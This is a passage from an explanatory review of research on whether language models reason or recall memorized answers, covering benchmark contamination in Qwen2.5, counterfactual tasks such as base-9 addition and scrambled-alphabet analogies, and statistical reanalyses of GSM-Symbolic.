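Patching also worked well in earlier layers, so it alone doesn't single out layers 18 to 20. But a separate analysis found that the model processed leaked and stable problems most differently in those layers, and a probe could best tell them apart at layer 20. Yan and colleagues propose an "Anchor-Adapter circuit", in which layers 18 to 20 (the Anchor) trigger retrieval of a memorized answer and layers from 21 onwards (the Adapters) reshape the signal so that the model outputs that answer.

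Restoring the original weights in parts of the trained model gives some support to this picture. The trained model scored 98 percent on the leaked MATH-500 problems. Its score fell to 86 percent with the original MLP weights restored in layers 18 to 20, and to 92 percent with them restored in layers 21 and 22 instead. Scores on stable problems hardly changed. Qwen3-8B, a newer model that also completes benchmark questions from memory, doesn't show the same patching pattern, so the circuit may not be common to contaminated models.

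Yan and colleagues also picked ten neurons in each layer that were highly active and whose output favoured tokens in the correct answer, and multiplied their activity by a chosen factor. At layer 18, turning these neurons down lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points, and turning them up raised it by 4.4. The neurons therefore affect the answer, but it is less clear that they retrieve a memory, because neurons that favour the correct answer could also help after a real calculation. The best evidence against this explanation is that the same adjustment had no consistent effect on an uncontaminated benchmark.

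A more selective version used a probe at layer 19 to decide when to intervene. It intervened on 79 of 128 leaked MATH-500 problems and turned 19 correct answers into wrong ones. It never intervened on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the probe detects something specific to the older problems. But the other 109 answers stayed correct, and this intervention gives no evidence that they came from the supposed circuit.

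All of this depends on how Yan and colleagues sorted the problems. "Leaked" describes a change in behaviour, from wrong to right, and they read it as a sign of memorization. A model that had learned to cope with the chat template would produce the same change. Three details suggest that the label is unreliable:

- The original model scored 78 percent on the leaked MATH-500 problems in the weight-restoring experiment, though it was supposed to have got them wrong. Its earlier failures may have depended on the settings or on chance.
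- The same rule produces a "leaked" group on LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues themselves use as their uncontaminated benchmark.
- They treat MinervaMath as contaminated, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4 percent of its questions at the 60 percent cut.

The internal evidence therefore can't independently confirm the behavioural evidence. It shows which parts of the model handle problems whose answers changed from wrong to right, but other evidence is needed to show whether those problems involve recall. The Knights and Knaves experiments, discussed later, also test whether recall uses separate parts of the model.

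### Answers without written steps

Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, test directly for memorized answers. Their zero-chain-of-thought probe (a test, not the kind of classifier described earlier) makes a model give its final answer without writing any steps first. With open models, they begin the response with words that introduce the answer, so the model can only fill it in. A model that has memorized the answers should do unusually well on this test.

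Some models can also solve problems without writing steps, so Lan and colleagues compare each problem with a reworded version that has different numbers. One original problem asks for the average number of pages per book when Jack has a 12-inch stack of 6 books, with 80 pages to the inch. The answer is 160. In the reworded version, Emily has a 15-inch stack of 5 notebooks, with 90 pages to the inch, and the answer is 270.

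Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct answered 53.1 percent of the original MATH problems correctly without writing out steps, but only 35.3 percent of the new versions. When Lan and colleagues reworded the originals and kept the numbers, it got 47.1 percent. The model therefore kept most of its advantage when the wording changed, which a prefix-completion test would not have detected. On GSM1k, which the model can't have seen, the scores were 23.5 and 22.0 percent, a difference well within what chance could produce.

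Competition problems often use numbers that cancel neatly, so changing them could make the calculation harder to do without writing it down. Lan and colleagues found no difference between the two versions when the model could write out its steps, but that doesn't fully rule this out. Their training experiment is better evidence against it. They trained the model on reworded versions of half the problems in Omni-MATH, another competition benchmark. Changing the numbers then lowered its score from 26.1 to 17.5 percent on that half, but only from 13.8 to 12.3 percent on the half it hadn't been trained on.

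The MATH problems in this test came from the benchmark's training set, which Qwen's developers say they used, while MATH-500 comes from the test set. The result therefore shows that Qwen2.5-Math can store answers to competition problems and produce them without visible reasoning, but not how many MATH-500 answers the model has stored.

### Which claims about Qwen2.5 hold up

Qwen2.5-Math-7B very likely saw much of MATH-500 during training. No other explanation fits its exact completions of half-finished questions, especially since it did much worse on newer benchmarks. Its MATH-500 score is therefore a poor measure of how it would do on new problems, and a higher score after further training is poor evidence that its reasoning has improved.

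The evidence that contamination caused the gains from random rewards is much weaker. Contamination may well have contributed, since the model had plenty to recall, but Mao's experiments show that random rewards can produce large gains without contamination, and the chat template accounts for much of the MATH-500 result. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would pretrain two copies of the same model, with MATH-500 in the data for only one, and then train both with random rewards.

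Yan's experiments support only the claim that, in this model, layers 18 to 20 matter for many of the answers that changed from wrong to right. They don't show that those layers are a memory system separate from reasoning.

None of the evidence shows that Qwen2.5 can't reason. When trained with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned to solve new arithmetic expressions better than the best of its earlier attempts. Its instruction-tuned version solved about a third of the altered MATH problems without writing any steps. Memorized answers helped it when it had to answer immediately. When it could write out its steps, it did as well on the altered problems as on the originals, so memorized answers made no measurable difference.

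## Base-9 addition and scrambled alphabets: changing the rules of a task

Changed-rule tests use problems that look like thousands of others in the training text, but change the rules so that the memorized answer is wrong. Researchers have tried this with number bases, chess openings and puzzles in a scrambled alphabet. In 2023, the leading models lost many points on most of these tests. By late 2026, the strongest model tested on the alphabet puzzles solved nearly all of them, although models still lost points on some harder tasks.

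### How the test works

Wu and colleagues, who write a task as a function *f*<sub>w</sub> of an input *x* under conditions *w*, define the model's answer as

*h*(*f*, *w*, *x*) = the *y* that maximizes *P*(*y* | a description of *f* and *x*, a description of *w*).

In words, it is the answer the model finds most probable after reading the problem and the conditions.

In 27 + 35, the units add up to twelve. In base 10, twelve is one ten and two units, so the answer is 62. In base 9, it is one nine and three units, so the answer is 63. The carry is 1 in both bases, but in base 9 it stands for nine instead of ten.

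Some sums, such as 21 + 34 = 55, come out the same in both bases because neither column reaches nine. Wu and colleagues left out such sums, so a model that kept adding in base 10 would score zero. This made the base-9 set slightly harder, since every sum in it has a carry, while about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 have none. But GPT-4 got only 18 of 1,000 base-10 sums wrong when asked to work step by step, so carrying itself gave it little trouble.

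The comprehension check asked for the next number after a given one. Half of the 200 base-9 questions used numbers ending in 8, such as 48. The other half used numbers ending in 0, where the next number is the same in any base, so a model that ignored the instruction would still score 50 percent. Claude 1.3 scored 47.5 percent and Google's PaLM-2 scored 53.5, so they may have failed at base-9 addition only because they had missed the rule. GPT-4 scored 90 percent, which means it got at least 80 of the 100 harder questions right.

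In the other ten tasks, models ran and wrote programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and tried to identify the subject and verb in sentences with an unfamiliar word order. They also reasoned from false premises, drew objects upside down, gave fingerings for chords on retuned guitars and recalled melodies in a different key. The remaining tasks used altered versions of compass directions, chess and the card game SET.

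### GPT-4's scores in 2023

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent on addition. The sums have two digits unless the row says otherwise.

| Condition | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension check | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| No request for steps | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Asked to think step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
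| Steps, after one worked example | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| Steps, after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Steps, four-digit sums, no examples | 24.0 | 14.6 | 83.4 | 8.9 | 9.1 |

GPT-4 usually gave the correct number after 48 in base 9 but got most of the sums wrong. It got some right, so it wasn't simply giving base-10 answers, which would all have been wrong.

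In the chess task, GPT-4 judged whether a four-move opening was legal. The changed version swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops. GPT-4 was right 87.8 percent of the time with the usual starting position and 53.6 percent with the changed one, where guessing would give 50. It answered every comprehension question about the new position correctly.

Wu and colleagues interpret such drops as overfitting to the usual version of a task, but the chess score doesn't look like pure recitation. Each opening was legal from exactly one of the two starting positions. If GPT-4 had kept judging openings from the ordinary starting position, nearly all its correct answers would have become wrong, and it would have scored about 12 percent. Its score of 54 percent suggests that it took the change into account but couldn't work out the new answers.

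In the compass task, the model read where three objects stood in a room and gave their coordinates. GPT-4 placed all three correctly in 98 of 100 rooms under the usual coordinate system. It did so in 71 rooms when north and south were swapped, and in only 23 when east and west were swapped. When the system was rotated by 180 degrees, it got 9 rooms right, fewer than the 17 or so expected from guessing.

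### Common and rare conditions

The two compass swaps should be equally hard, since each reverses one axis, but they differ in how often they appear in text. The task's usual system has *y* increasing downwards, as in most image software, so swapping north and south makes *y* increase upwards, as on an ordinary graph. Far less text has east on the left. Familiarity is therefore a more likely explanation than difficulty for the difference between 71 and 23.

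Number bases show the same effect. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16 and rarely use 9 or 11. GPT-4 did better in the two common bases, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10.

These comparisons partly answer a doubt that Wu and colleagues raise about their own method. They admit that base 9 may be harder than base 10 because its sums tend to have more digits, and that base 11 has an extra digit. But by the same argument, base 8 should be harder than base 9, and GPT-4 did much better in base 8. Comparing two unusual rules is therefore more informative than comparing an unusual rule with the usual one.

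Researchers also can't tell how rare any condition was in the training data. For instance, the web may well contain programs that draw upside-down houses. If so, the test would underestimate how badly a model handles a rule it has never seen.

Worked examples helped more in some bases than in others. A single example raised GPT-4's base-8 score from 60.2 to 97.3 percent, so the score without examples had understated what the model could do. Sixteen examples raised its base-9 score to 88.4 percent, with the gains levelling off. In bases 11 and 16, one example lowered the score, perhaps because these bases use letters as digits.

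Scores under the usual and changed rules also tended to rise and fall together. GPT-4 did worse on longer sums in every base, and chords that were hard on a normal guitar were also hard on a retuned one. Models that did better under the usual rules mostly did better under the new ones. The compass task was an exception. After a 180-degree rotation, PaLM-2 got 91 percent of rooms right, while GPT-4 got 9 percent.

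Wu and colleagues take the general pattern as a sign of some transferable skill and conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. The 38.6 percent score in base 9 is better evidence for this than the fact that scores rise and fall together. Longer sums give any method more chances to go wrong, so two unrelated methods would also get worse together.

They also see a sign of memorization in how slowly accuracy fell in base 10 as the sums got longer. That argument is weak, because a model with a fixed chance of error per column in each base would also show a slow fall in base 10 and a steep one in base 9. Going from two digits to four would square its accuracy, which would take GPT-4 from 98.2 to 96.4 percent in base 10 and from 38.6 to 14.9 percent in base 9. It actually scored 83.4 and 14.6 percent. The base-9 score is very close to the prediction, but the base-10 score fell further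 than predicted. Scores in bases 8, 11 and 16 also fell further, so a constant error rate isn't the full explanation.

None of these scores shows how GPT-4 reached its answers. Later work traced addition inside models directly.

### The letter-string dispute

Unlike base-9 addition, where the prompt states the rule, letter-string analogies require the solver to discover the rule and then apply it. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, what does *i j k l* become? Most people say *i j k m*, because they see the last letter move one step along the alphabet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised these puzzles as a small, controlled setting for studying analogy. They have no strictly correct answer (*i j k e* follows the rule "replace the last letter with *e*"), so researchers count the answer they consider most abstract as correct.

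Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3 with 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Their puzzles used six kinds of change:

- adding the next letter
- moving the last letter forward
- moving the first letter back
- removing a repeated letter
- repairing a wrong letter
- sorting the letters

Harder versions doubled the letters, reversed the sequence or added other complications. The odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times as high for GPT-3 as for the students. If the students had solved half the puzzles, GPT-3 would have solved about 64 percent. GPT-3 also tended to struggle with the same kinds of puzzle as the students. Webb and colleagues concluded that large language models had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without being trained on them.

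Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that similar puzzles appear on many websites, so GPT-3's training data might include them. They gave GPT-3 a reordered alphabet in the prompt, beginning *x y l k w b f z* and continuing with *t n j r q a h*. They also doubled the step from one letter to two, so if *x y l k* becomes *x y l b*, skipping *w*, then *t n j r* should become *t n j a*, skipping *q*.

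GPT-3 solved fewer than 10 percent of the puzzles in four of the six categories. It did much better in the other two, sorting and removing repeated letters, where the answer uses only letters already in the puzzle. The 121 students who took the test did about as well as they had with the ordinary alphabet, so the new puzzles weren't unreasonably hard. But the very low scores came from puzzles that changed both the order of the alphabet and the step size, so they don't show how much the new order alone hurt GPT-3's performance.

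Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabet more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, using seven alphabets for each number, and also replaced the letters with symbols. They gave the puzzles to 263 people online and to three GPT models. On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy hardly changed across alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell, most of all with symbols. Averaged over every alphabet, including the ordinary one, people solved 75.4 percent, GPT-3 48.8 percent and GPT-4 45.2 percent.

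The contrast faded as the puzzles got harder. With three complications, people solved 26.0 percent and GPT-4 19.5 percent, and neither did much worse when the alphabet was scrambled. Scrambling can lower a model's score only on puzzles the model could otherwise solve.

Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether GPT-4 understood the partly reordered alphabets. It always named the next letter correctly, and it named the previous letter correctly 97 percent of the time, even when the letters involved had moved. GPT-4 could therefore follow the new letter order, but it often failed to use that order in an analogy.

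### The reply: letting the model run code

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that scrambled-alphabet puzzles test counting as well as analogy. They said that a model must convert each letter to its position in the list to solve one, and that language models are bad at counting. For example, *b f z t* occupies positions 6 to 9 in the scrambled order. Changing it to *b f z n* moves the last position from 9 to 10, and the same change turns *p d i c* (positions 21 to 24) into *p d i s*.

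They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run Python code. It usually used code to find positions without being told to. The test had 60 puzzles in which letters moved one step and 60 in which they moved two. Going by the published error counts, GPT-4 solved 40 of the one-step puzzles (67 percent) and 30 of the two-step puzzles (50 percent). People were tested in separate groups of 99 and 97, and each person attempted six puzzles. A later paper that reused the test reports that people averaged 51.5 percent on the two-step puzzles. The difference between people and GPT-4 with code was not statistically significant, though with only 60 puzzles in each set the test could easily miss a gap of several points. GPT-4 without code did far worse than people.

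Webb and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 had seen Hodel and West's alphabet in training. Using code, GPT-4 did about as well on a newly scrambled alphabet, so memorization is unlikely to explain its performance.

Lewis and Mitchell reject the claim about counting because a solver only needs to know that *s* comes after *c*, not that *c* is the 24th letter. They are clearly right about one-step puzzles, and a two-step puzzle only requires skipping one letter. GPT-4's near-perfect comprehension scores also show that it could find neighbouring letters without running code.

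Still, finding one neighbour is easier than solving a whole puzzle. The model has to compare two strings, identify what changed, find the matching place in a third string and look up a new letter. GPT-4 without code had to do all this with no written steps, because the prompt asked for the answer alone and forbade any explanation. The version with code wrote out its reasoning at length, so the comparison can't show whether the code or the written reasoning made the difference. Testing a version that wrote out its steps but couldn't run code would have separated the two.

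The best evidence that code itself mattered comes from ten puzzles that asked for the next letter in a sequence that moves two letters at a time. GPT-4 got nine wrong, each time assuming the step was one letter instead of using code to measure it. It did use code in the puzzle it got right. But ten puzzles is a very small sample, and code helped much less elsewhere. GPT-4 failed all 20 puzzles about repairing a wrong letter and 14 of the 20 about sorting.

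Some of these errors were reasonable answers to an ambiguous puzzle. In one sorting puzzle, *x k l y w* becomes *x y l k w*, and the solver must change *h r q a j* in the same way. Sorting gives *j r q a h*. But the first change also swaps the second and fourth letters, and that swap gives *h a q r j*. Webb and colleagues found that 46 percent of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39 percent of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

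The code removes an obstacle, but it also changes the task. Once the letters have become numbers, the model can continue a familiar sequence such as 6, 7, 8 instead of working in a strange order. A person could do the same with base-9 addition by converting 27 and 35 to 25 and 32 in base 10, adding them to get 57, and converting that back to 63. This gives the right answer without carrying at nine. Wu and colleagues saw the same loophole in their own tasks. For the upside-down drawings, they told models not to use a function that rotates the picture. They found no way to close the loophole in the logic task, where a model can internally replace odd words with sensible ones. That may be one reason GPT-4's score there fell only from 98.8 to 82.7 percent.

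The reply therefore supports a narrower claim than the original paper made. GPT-4 could often recognize the relation in an unfamiliar alphabet and devise a way to apply it, which takes more than repeating known puzzles. But the experiment doesn't show that the model could follow a new alphabetical order without first translating it into a familiar one.

### Reasoning models

All these experiments used models that predate the training now used to produce long chains of thought. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was an early model trained this way. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1 on common and rare versions of five tasks. One task was to form an acronym from the first letter of each word (common) or the second (rare). Another was to decode a message in which every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet,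 a popular way to hide spoilers online, or 12 places, which is rare.

Earlier models did much worse on at least some of the rare versions. On the standard problems, o1 scored about the same on both versions of each task, including 100 and 99.9 percent on acronyms. But scores this close to the maximum can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. They had o1 sort words that all began with *i*, and decode messages that turned into less predictable text. It then did better at alphabetical order than at reverse order, and better at the 13-place code than at the 12-place one. (The 13-place code is also more forgiving. In an alphabet of 26 letters, moving 13 places in the wrong direction still gives the right letter.)

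On acronyms and codes, o1 wrote a much longer hidden chain of thought for the rare version of the task, even when it was equally accurate on both versions. The unfamiliar rule seems to have been harder for o1 and to have required more reasoning for the same accuracy. Its decoding accuracy also depended on how predictable the answer was, ranging from 47 percent for the least likely messages to 92 percent for the most likely, although the procedure was the same for all of them.

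Smaller models trained by reinforcement learning still showed large drops in accuracy a year later. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model with about 7 billion weights fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent when the problems used rules that contradict known facts, and one with 3 billion fell from 64.2 to 36.0. It says that such models consistently recite what they have memorized. That seems too strong, unless many of the remaining correct answers were lucky guesses.

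By 2026, the best models scored far higher than the people tested in the alphabet dispute. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 1,200 puzzles from the test that Webb and colleagues had used in their reply. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the older results for comparison.

| Solver | One-step puzzles | Two-step puzzles |
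|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |
| GPT-4 with code, 2024 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| People, 2024 | not given | 51.5 |

Long and colleagues didn't test the models on the ordinary alphabet, so they couldn't measure how much scrambling lowered each model's score. This hardly matters for GPT-5.4, because even a perfect score on the ordinary alphabet would be less than one point above its scrambled score on the one-step puzzles and less than three points above it on the others. They describe adjusting how much the model reasons but don't mention a tool for running code. If GPT-5.4 had no such tool, its result answers the counting objection better than the 2024 reply did.

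The newer models may have trained on these puzzles, which had been online for some time and all used the same scrambled alphabet. The other four models may be better at analogies than their scores suggest, because exact scoring marks an answer wrong even when it follows a valid alternative rule. Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3 percent of the two-step puzzles about repairing a wrong letter, a category in which GPT-4 had often given such answers.

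The gap has therefore closed, or nearly closed, for the strongest model on these short puzzles. Because o1's scores are already close to the maximum, a gap may be easier to detect on harder tasks, such as the altered programming tasks from Qin and colleagues described earlier. Two recent models each lost more than 13 points on those, though perhaps partly because the altered tasks were harder.

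## GSM-Symbolic: changing the names and numbers

GSM-Symbolic changes details of a problem, such as names and numbers, but keeps its rules, which makes it a milder test than scrambling the alphabet. In October 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, gave it to 25 models and concluded that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning. Later analyses found that chance and the larger numbers in the changed problems could explain much of the evidence, but not the most striking part.

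The paper defines reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal, a word meant to exclude memorized solutions and imitations of familiar steps. But a new version of a public problem needs exactly the same steps as the original, so a model could pass by memorizing those steps and inserting the new numbers. By the paper's definition, then, a high score would be weak evidence of reasoning, and the test is mainly useful when models fail it.

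### From a problem to a template

In one GSM8K problem, a nephew has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings his total to 62 toys. The task is to find the number of balls in the tube, which is 14. The template gives each number a range and requires the four kinds of toy to add up to the total. The first version below is from the test, and the second is made up to fit the same template.

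| Variable | Original | Range in the template | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 | 71 | 12 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 | 47 | 25 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 100 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 100 to 500 | 238 | 177 |
| Bouncy balls (answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 | 90 | 100 |

The template can't produce the original problem, because 62 and 14 fall outside its ranges. Every version has a larger total and a larger answer than the original.

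Mirzadeh and colleagues made templates from 100 randomly chosen GSM8K test problems and generated 50 versions of each, producing 50 sets of 100 problems. They checked ten versions of each template by hand, and looked again at any problem that fewer than two models had solved. Each prompt included eight solved examples, and nearly all the models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

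### The results in 2024

The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the models.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
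| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names made little difference to average accuracy. Changing the numbers lowered it more, and changing both lowered it further. The strongest models lost little or no accuracy.

GSM-Symbolic also tests models on problems with added clauses. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. An extra clause cuts the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. A second takes 25 percent off any bill above $10, which lowers the cost to $18. Weaker models did much worse on these versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues note that accuracy fell faster with each added clause, and they consider this a sign of pattern matching. But the new clauses require extra steps, and the discount requires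 a comparison that the original problem didn't. A model that reasons imperfectly would lose accuracy too, so this part of the study measures how well models handle harder problems.

Adding irrelevant details lowered scores the most. Mirzadeh and colleagues call the problems with these details GSM-NoOp, after "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The paper reports drops of up to 65 percent, which matches Phi-3-mini's fall from 83.7 percent on the full GSM8K test to 18.0 percent on GSM-NoOp.

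### How much could be chance

If a model can solve 85 percent of problems like these, its score on 100 of them has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 3.6 percentage points, so any score from 78 to 92 would be unremarkable. Phi-3-mini's drop from 85.0 to 80.7 is only slightly more than one standard error. Averaging over 5,000 new versions makes the 80.7 more precise, but the 85.0 still depends on 100 answers.

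Chance also explains most of the variation that Mirzadeh and colleagues were surprised to find between sets. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1 percent, and its best and worst sets were about 15 points apart. At that average, the standard error for one set is 3.8 points. The best and worst of 50 random scores usually lie about four and a half standard errors apart, so chance alone would produce a range of roughly 17 points. The spread also widens as problems get harder, because the standard error is proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which grows as accuracy *p* falls towards one half.

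*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, tested each model's change for statistical significance. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. Taking the models together, it found weak evidence of a general decline.

Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treats the score on the original problems as exact. They accept that the declines wouldn't be statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject the assumption that solving a problem is like tossing a weighted coin. They argue that a true reasoner either understands a grade-school problem or doesn't, so anyone who solves the original should also solve it with different names. But Gemma2-9b sometimes failed the renamed version of a problem it had solved.

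This is a fair point about consistency, and the score used in the Knights and Knaves experiments, discussed later, builds on a similar idea. But it doesn't support the claim that average accuracy fell, which still depends on which 100 problems the test included. An inconsistent solver may also be reasoning, but carelessly. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that people would rarely make mistakes on such problems, but they didn't test any people.

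### The 2026 reanalysis

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the test on 20 of the open models and analysed the answers problem by problem.

The 5,000 answers from each model aren't independent pieces of evidence. A model that can't work out that the toy problem requires subtraction will fail nearly all 50 versions, and one that can will solve most of them. The 50 versions therefore provide a lot of information about how a model does on that problem, but much less about how it does on problems in general.

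A mixed model, a standard statistical method, handles this by giving each problem its own baseline difficulty. If *p* is the chance of a correct answer to a version of problem *t*, then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *u*<sub>t</sub> + *bv*.

Here *a* is the language model's general level, *u*<sub>t</sub> is the adjustment for problem *t*, and *v* is 0 for the original and 1 for a generated version. The number of interest, *b*, measures how much worse the model does on generated versions of the same problem. For Phi-2, the odds of a correct answer on a generated version are 0.23 times the odds on the original. If it had an even chance of solving an original problem, it would have about a 19 percent chance of solving a generated version.

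To judge whether *b* could be zero, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 problems at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and refitted the equation. They did this 2,000 times for each model. Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop. But with 20 models, about one would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by luck. After a correction for this, only Phi-2 remained, with a drop of 20.3 points. (It had also lost points on GSM1k.)

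The other 19 models may still have been affected. Nineteen of the 20 scores fell, and the average change across all 20 was a drop of 5.3 points. With only 100 problems, a drop of that size in a single model can easily go undetected. The fact that nearly all the scores fell is some evidence of a real decline, but it is weaker than it looks because every comparison uses the same 100 original problems. If those happened to have easy numbers, all the models would lose points when the numbers changed.

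The rerun also casts doubt on some of the published scores. In the original results table, Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version have the same average and standard deviation on the new problems, 25.6 and 3.25. Four other pairs of models match in the same way, which suggests a copying error. In the rerun, Gemma-7b scored 48.0 percent on the original problems and 47.7 percent on the new versions, a drop of 0.3 points instead of the published 24.4. Llama3-8b belongs to another of these pairs. It was the only model that had seemed to do significantly better on the new versions, but in the rerun it did worse on them than on the originals.

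### Larger numbers and other prompts

The new versions contain larger numbers than the originals. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem. The original toy problem comes to 5.1, and the version with 238 toys comes to 7.4. When they added this measure to the equation, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. For one of those four, Gemma-2b, the estimated effect hardly changed and only became less certain, so the result doesn't prove that larger numbers caused the drop in all four.

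Whether these errors count against reasoning depends on whether arithmetic is part of it. Długosz and colleagues think it isn't, and Mirzadeh and colleagues also meant to test logic rather than calculation. Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that arithmetic could not explain the drop in accuracy, because 98.9 percent of Gemma2-9b-it's written calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on the new versions. But if a problem takes four calculations and any error makes the final answer wrong, those rates imply accuracies of 95.7 and 93.4 percent. That 2.3-point difference is a large part of the 3.4 points the model lost in the rerun. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) has a cleaner design that varies the number of digits and the number of operations separately.

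Długosz and colleagues then gave the eight affected models four other prompts. Two reworded the solved examples in plain English, and one of these used the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The other two asked the model to write a short Python program, which a computer then ran. The table shows the change in accuracy from the original problems to the new versions, in percentage points.

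| Model | Original prompt | Plain English | With headings | Code | Structured code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | −20.3 | −8.0 | −17.0 | +3.6 | −2.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −7.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −4.4 | −2.9 |
| Gemma-2b | −7.0 | −10.1 | +2.5 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-2-9b | −7.9 | −5.5 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-7b-it | −8.2 | +0.6 | −0.7 | −6.4 | −2.4 |
| Mathstral-7B | −6.9 | −4.3 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +1.6 |
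| Llama-3-8B | −7.6 | −4.4 | −2.8 | +7.1 | +0.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | −8.5 | −0.3 | −5.8 | +2.4 | −2.9 |

The pattern is clearest for Phi-2, whose drop in accuracy nearly disappeared when a computer did the arithmetic. It could apparently set up the new problems about as well as the old ones. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues suspect that learned patterns caused the drop, because it was significant only with the original prompt and larger numbers didn't explain it.

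Such diagnoses are less certain for the other models. Długosz and colleagues retested these eight because their drops under the original prompt were statistically significant, and chance had probably made some of those drops larger than they would be on a second measurement. The prompts themselves also had large effects. Llama-3-8B solved 55 percent of the original problems with the first prompt but only 21 and 16 percent with the two plain-English ones, often because it left the answer blank. Rewording the examples therefore lowered its score far more than changing the numbers did.

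### Small kiwis and last year's prices

The reanalysis did not cover the irrelevant-detail test, the longer problems or any of OpenAI's models. The ICLR Blogposts critique checked the irrelevant-detail results and found a significant drop in every model, so chance can't explain the drops.

A better objection is that some of the added details may be relevant. School problems rarely mention a number for no reason, so a solver might infer that the small kiwis shouldn't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this idea. Apple never released GSM-NoOp, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 add a detail to each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, 945 of which were usable. The drops for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 closely matched the original ones. GPT-5.5 then judged the added detail to be truly irrelevant in only 117 of the problems. On those, the models lost between 0 and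 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

The test used the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024, so better models can't be the whole explanation. But the filter may have made the test easier, because a language model selected the details and may have kept those that language models easily ignore. A second model kept 36 percent of the details, compared with 12 percent for the first, and their selections often differed, though the drop was small enough to be due to chance with either filter.

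Ambiguity also can't explain every error in the original study. One problem asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies, and mentions that prices were 10 percent lower last year. The answer is $291. OpenAI's o1-preview subtracted 10 percent and answered $261.90, which no sensible reading of the question supports.

The amount of irrelevant text matters too. In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) filled up to 90 percent of a model's context window with encyclopedia pages, financial documents and news. GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K problems fell by 62.5 points, and o1-preview's by 3.6. Each test had only 56 problems, so o1-preview's drop amounts to two problems. When they added only a few harmless sentences to the problem, GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall.

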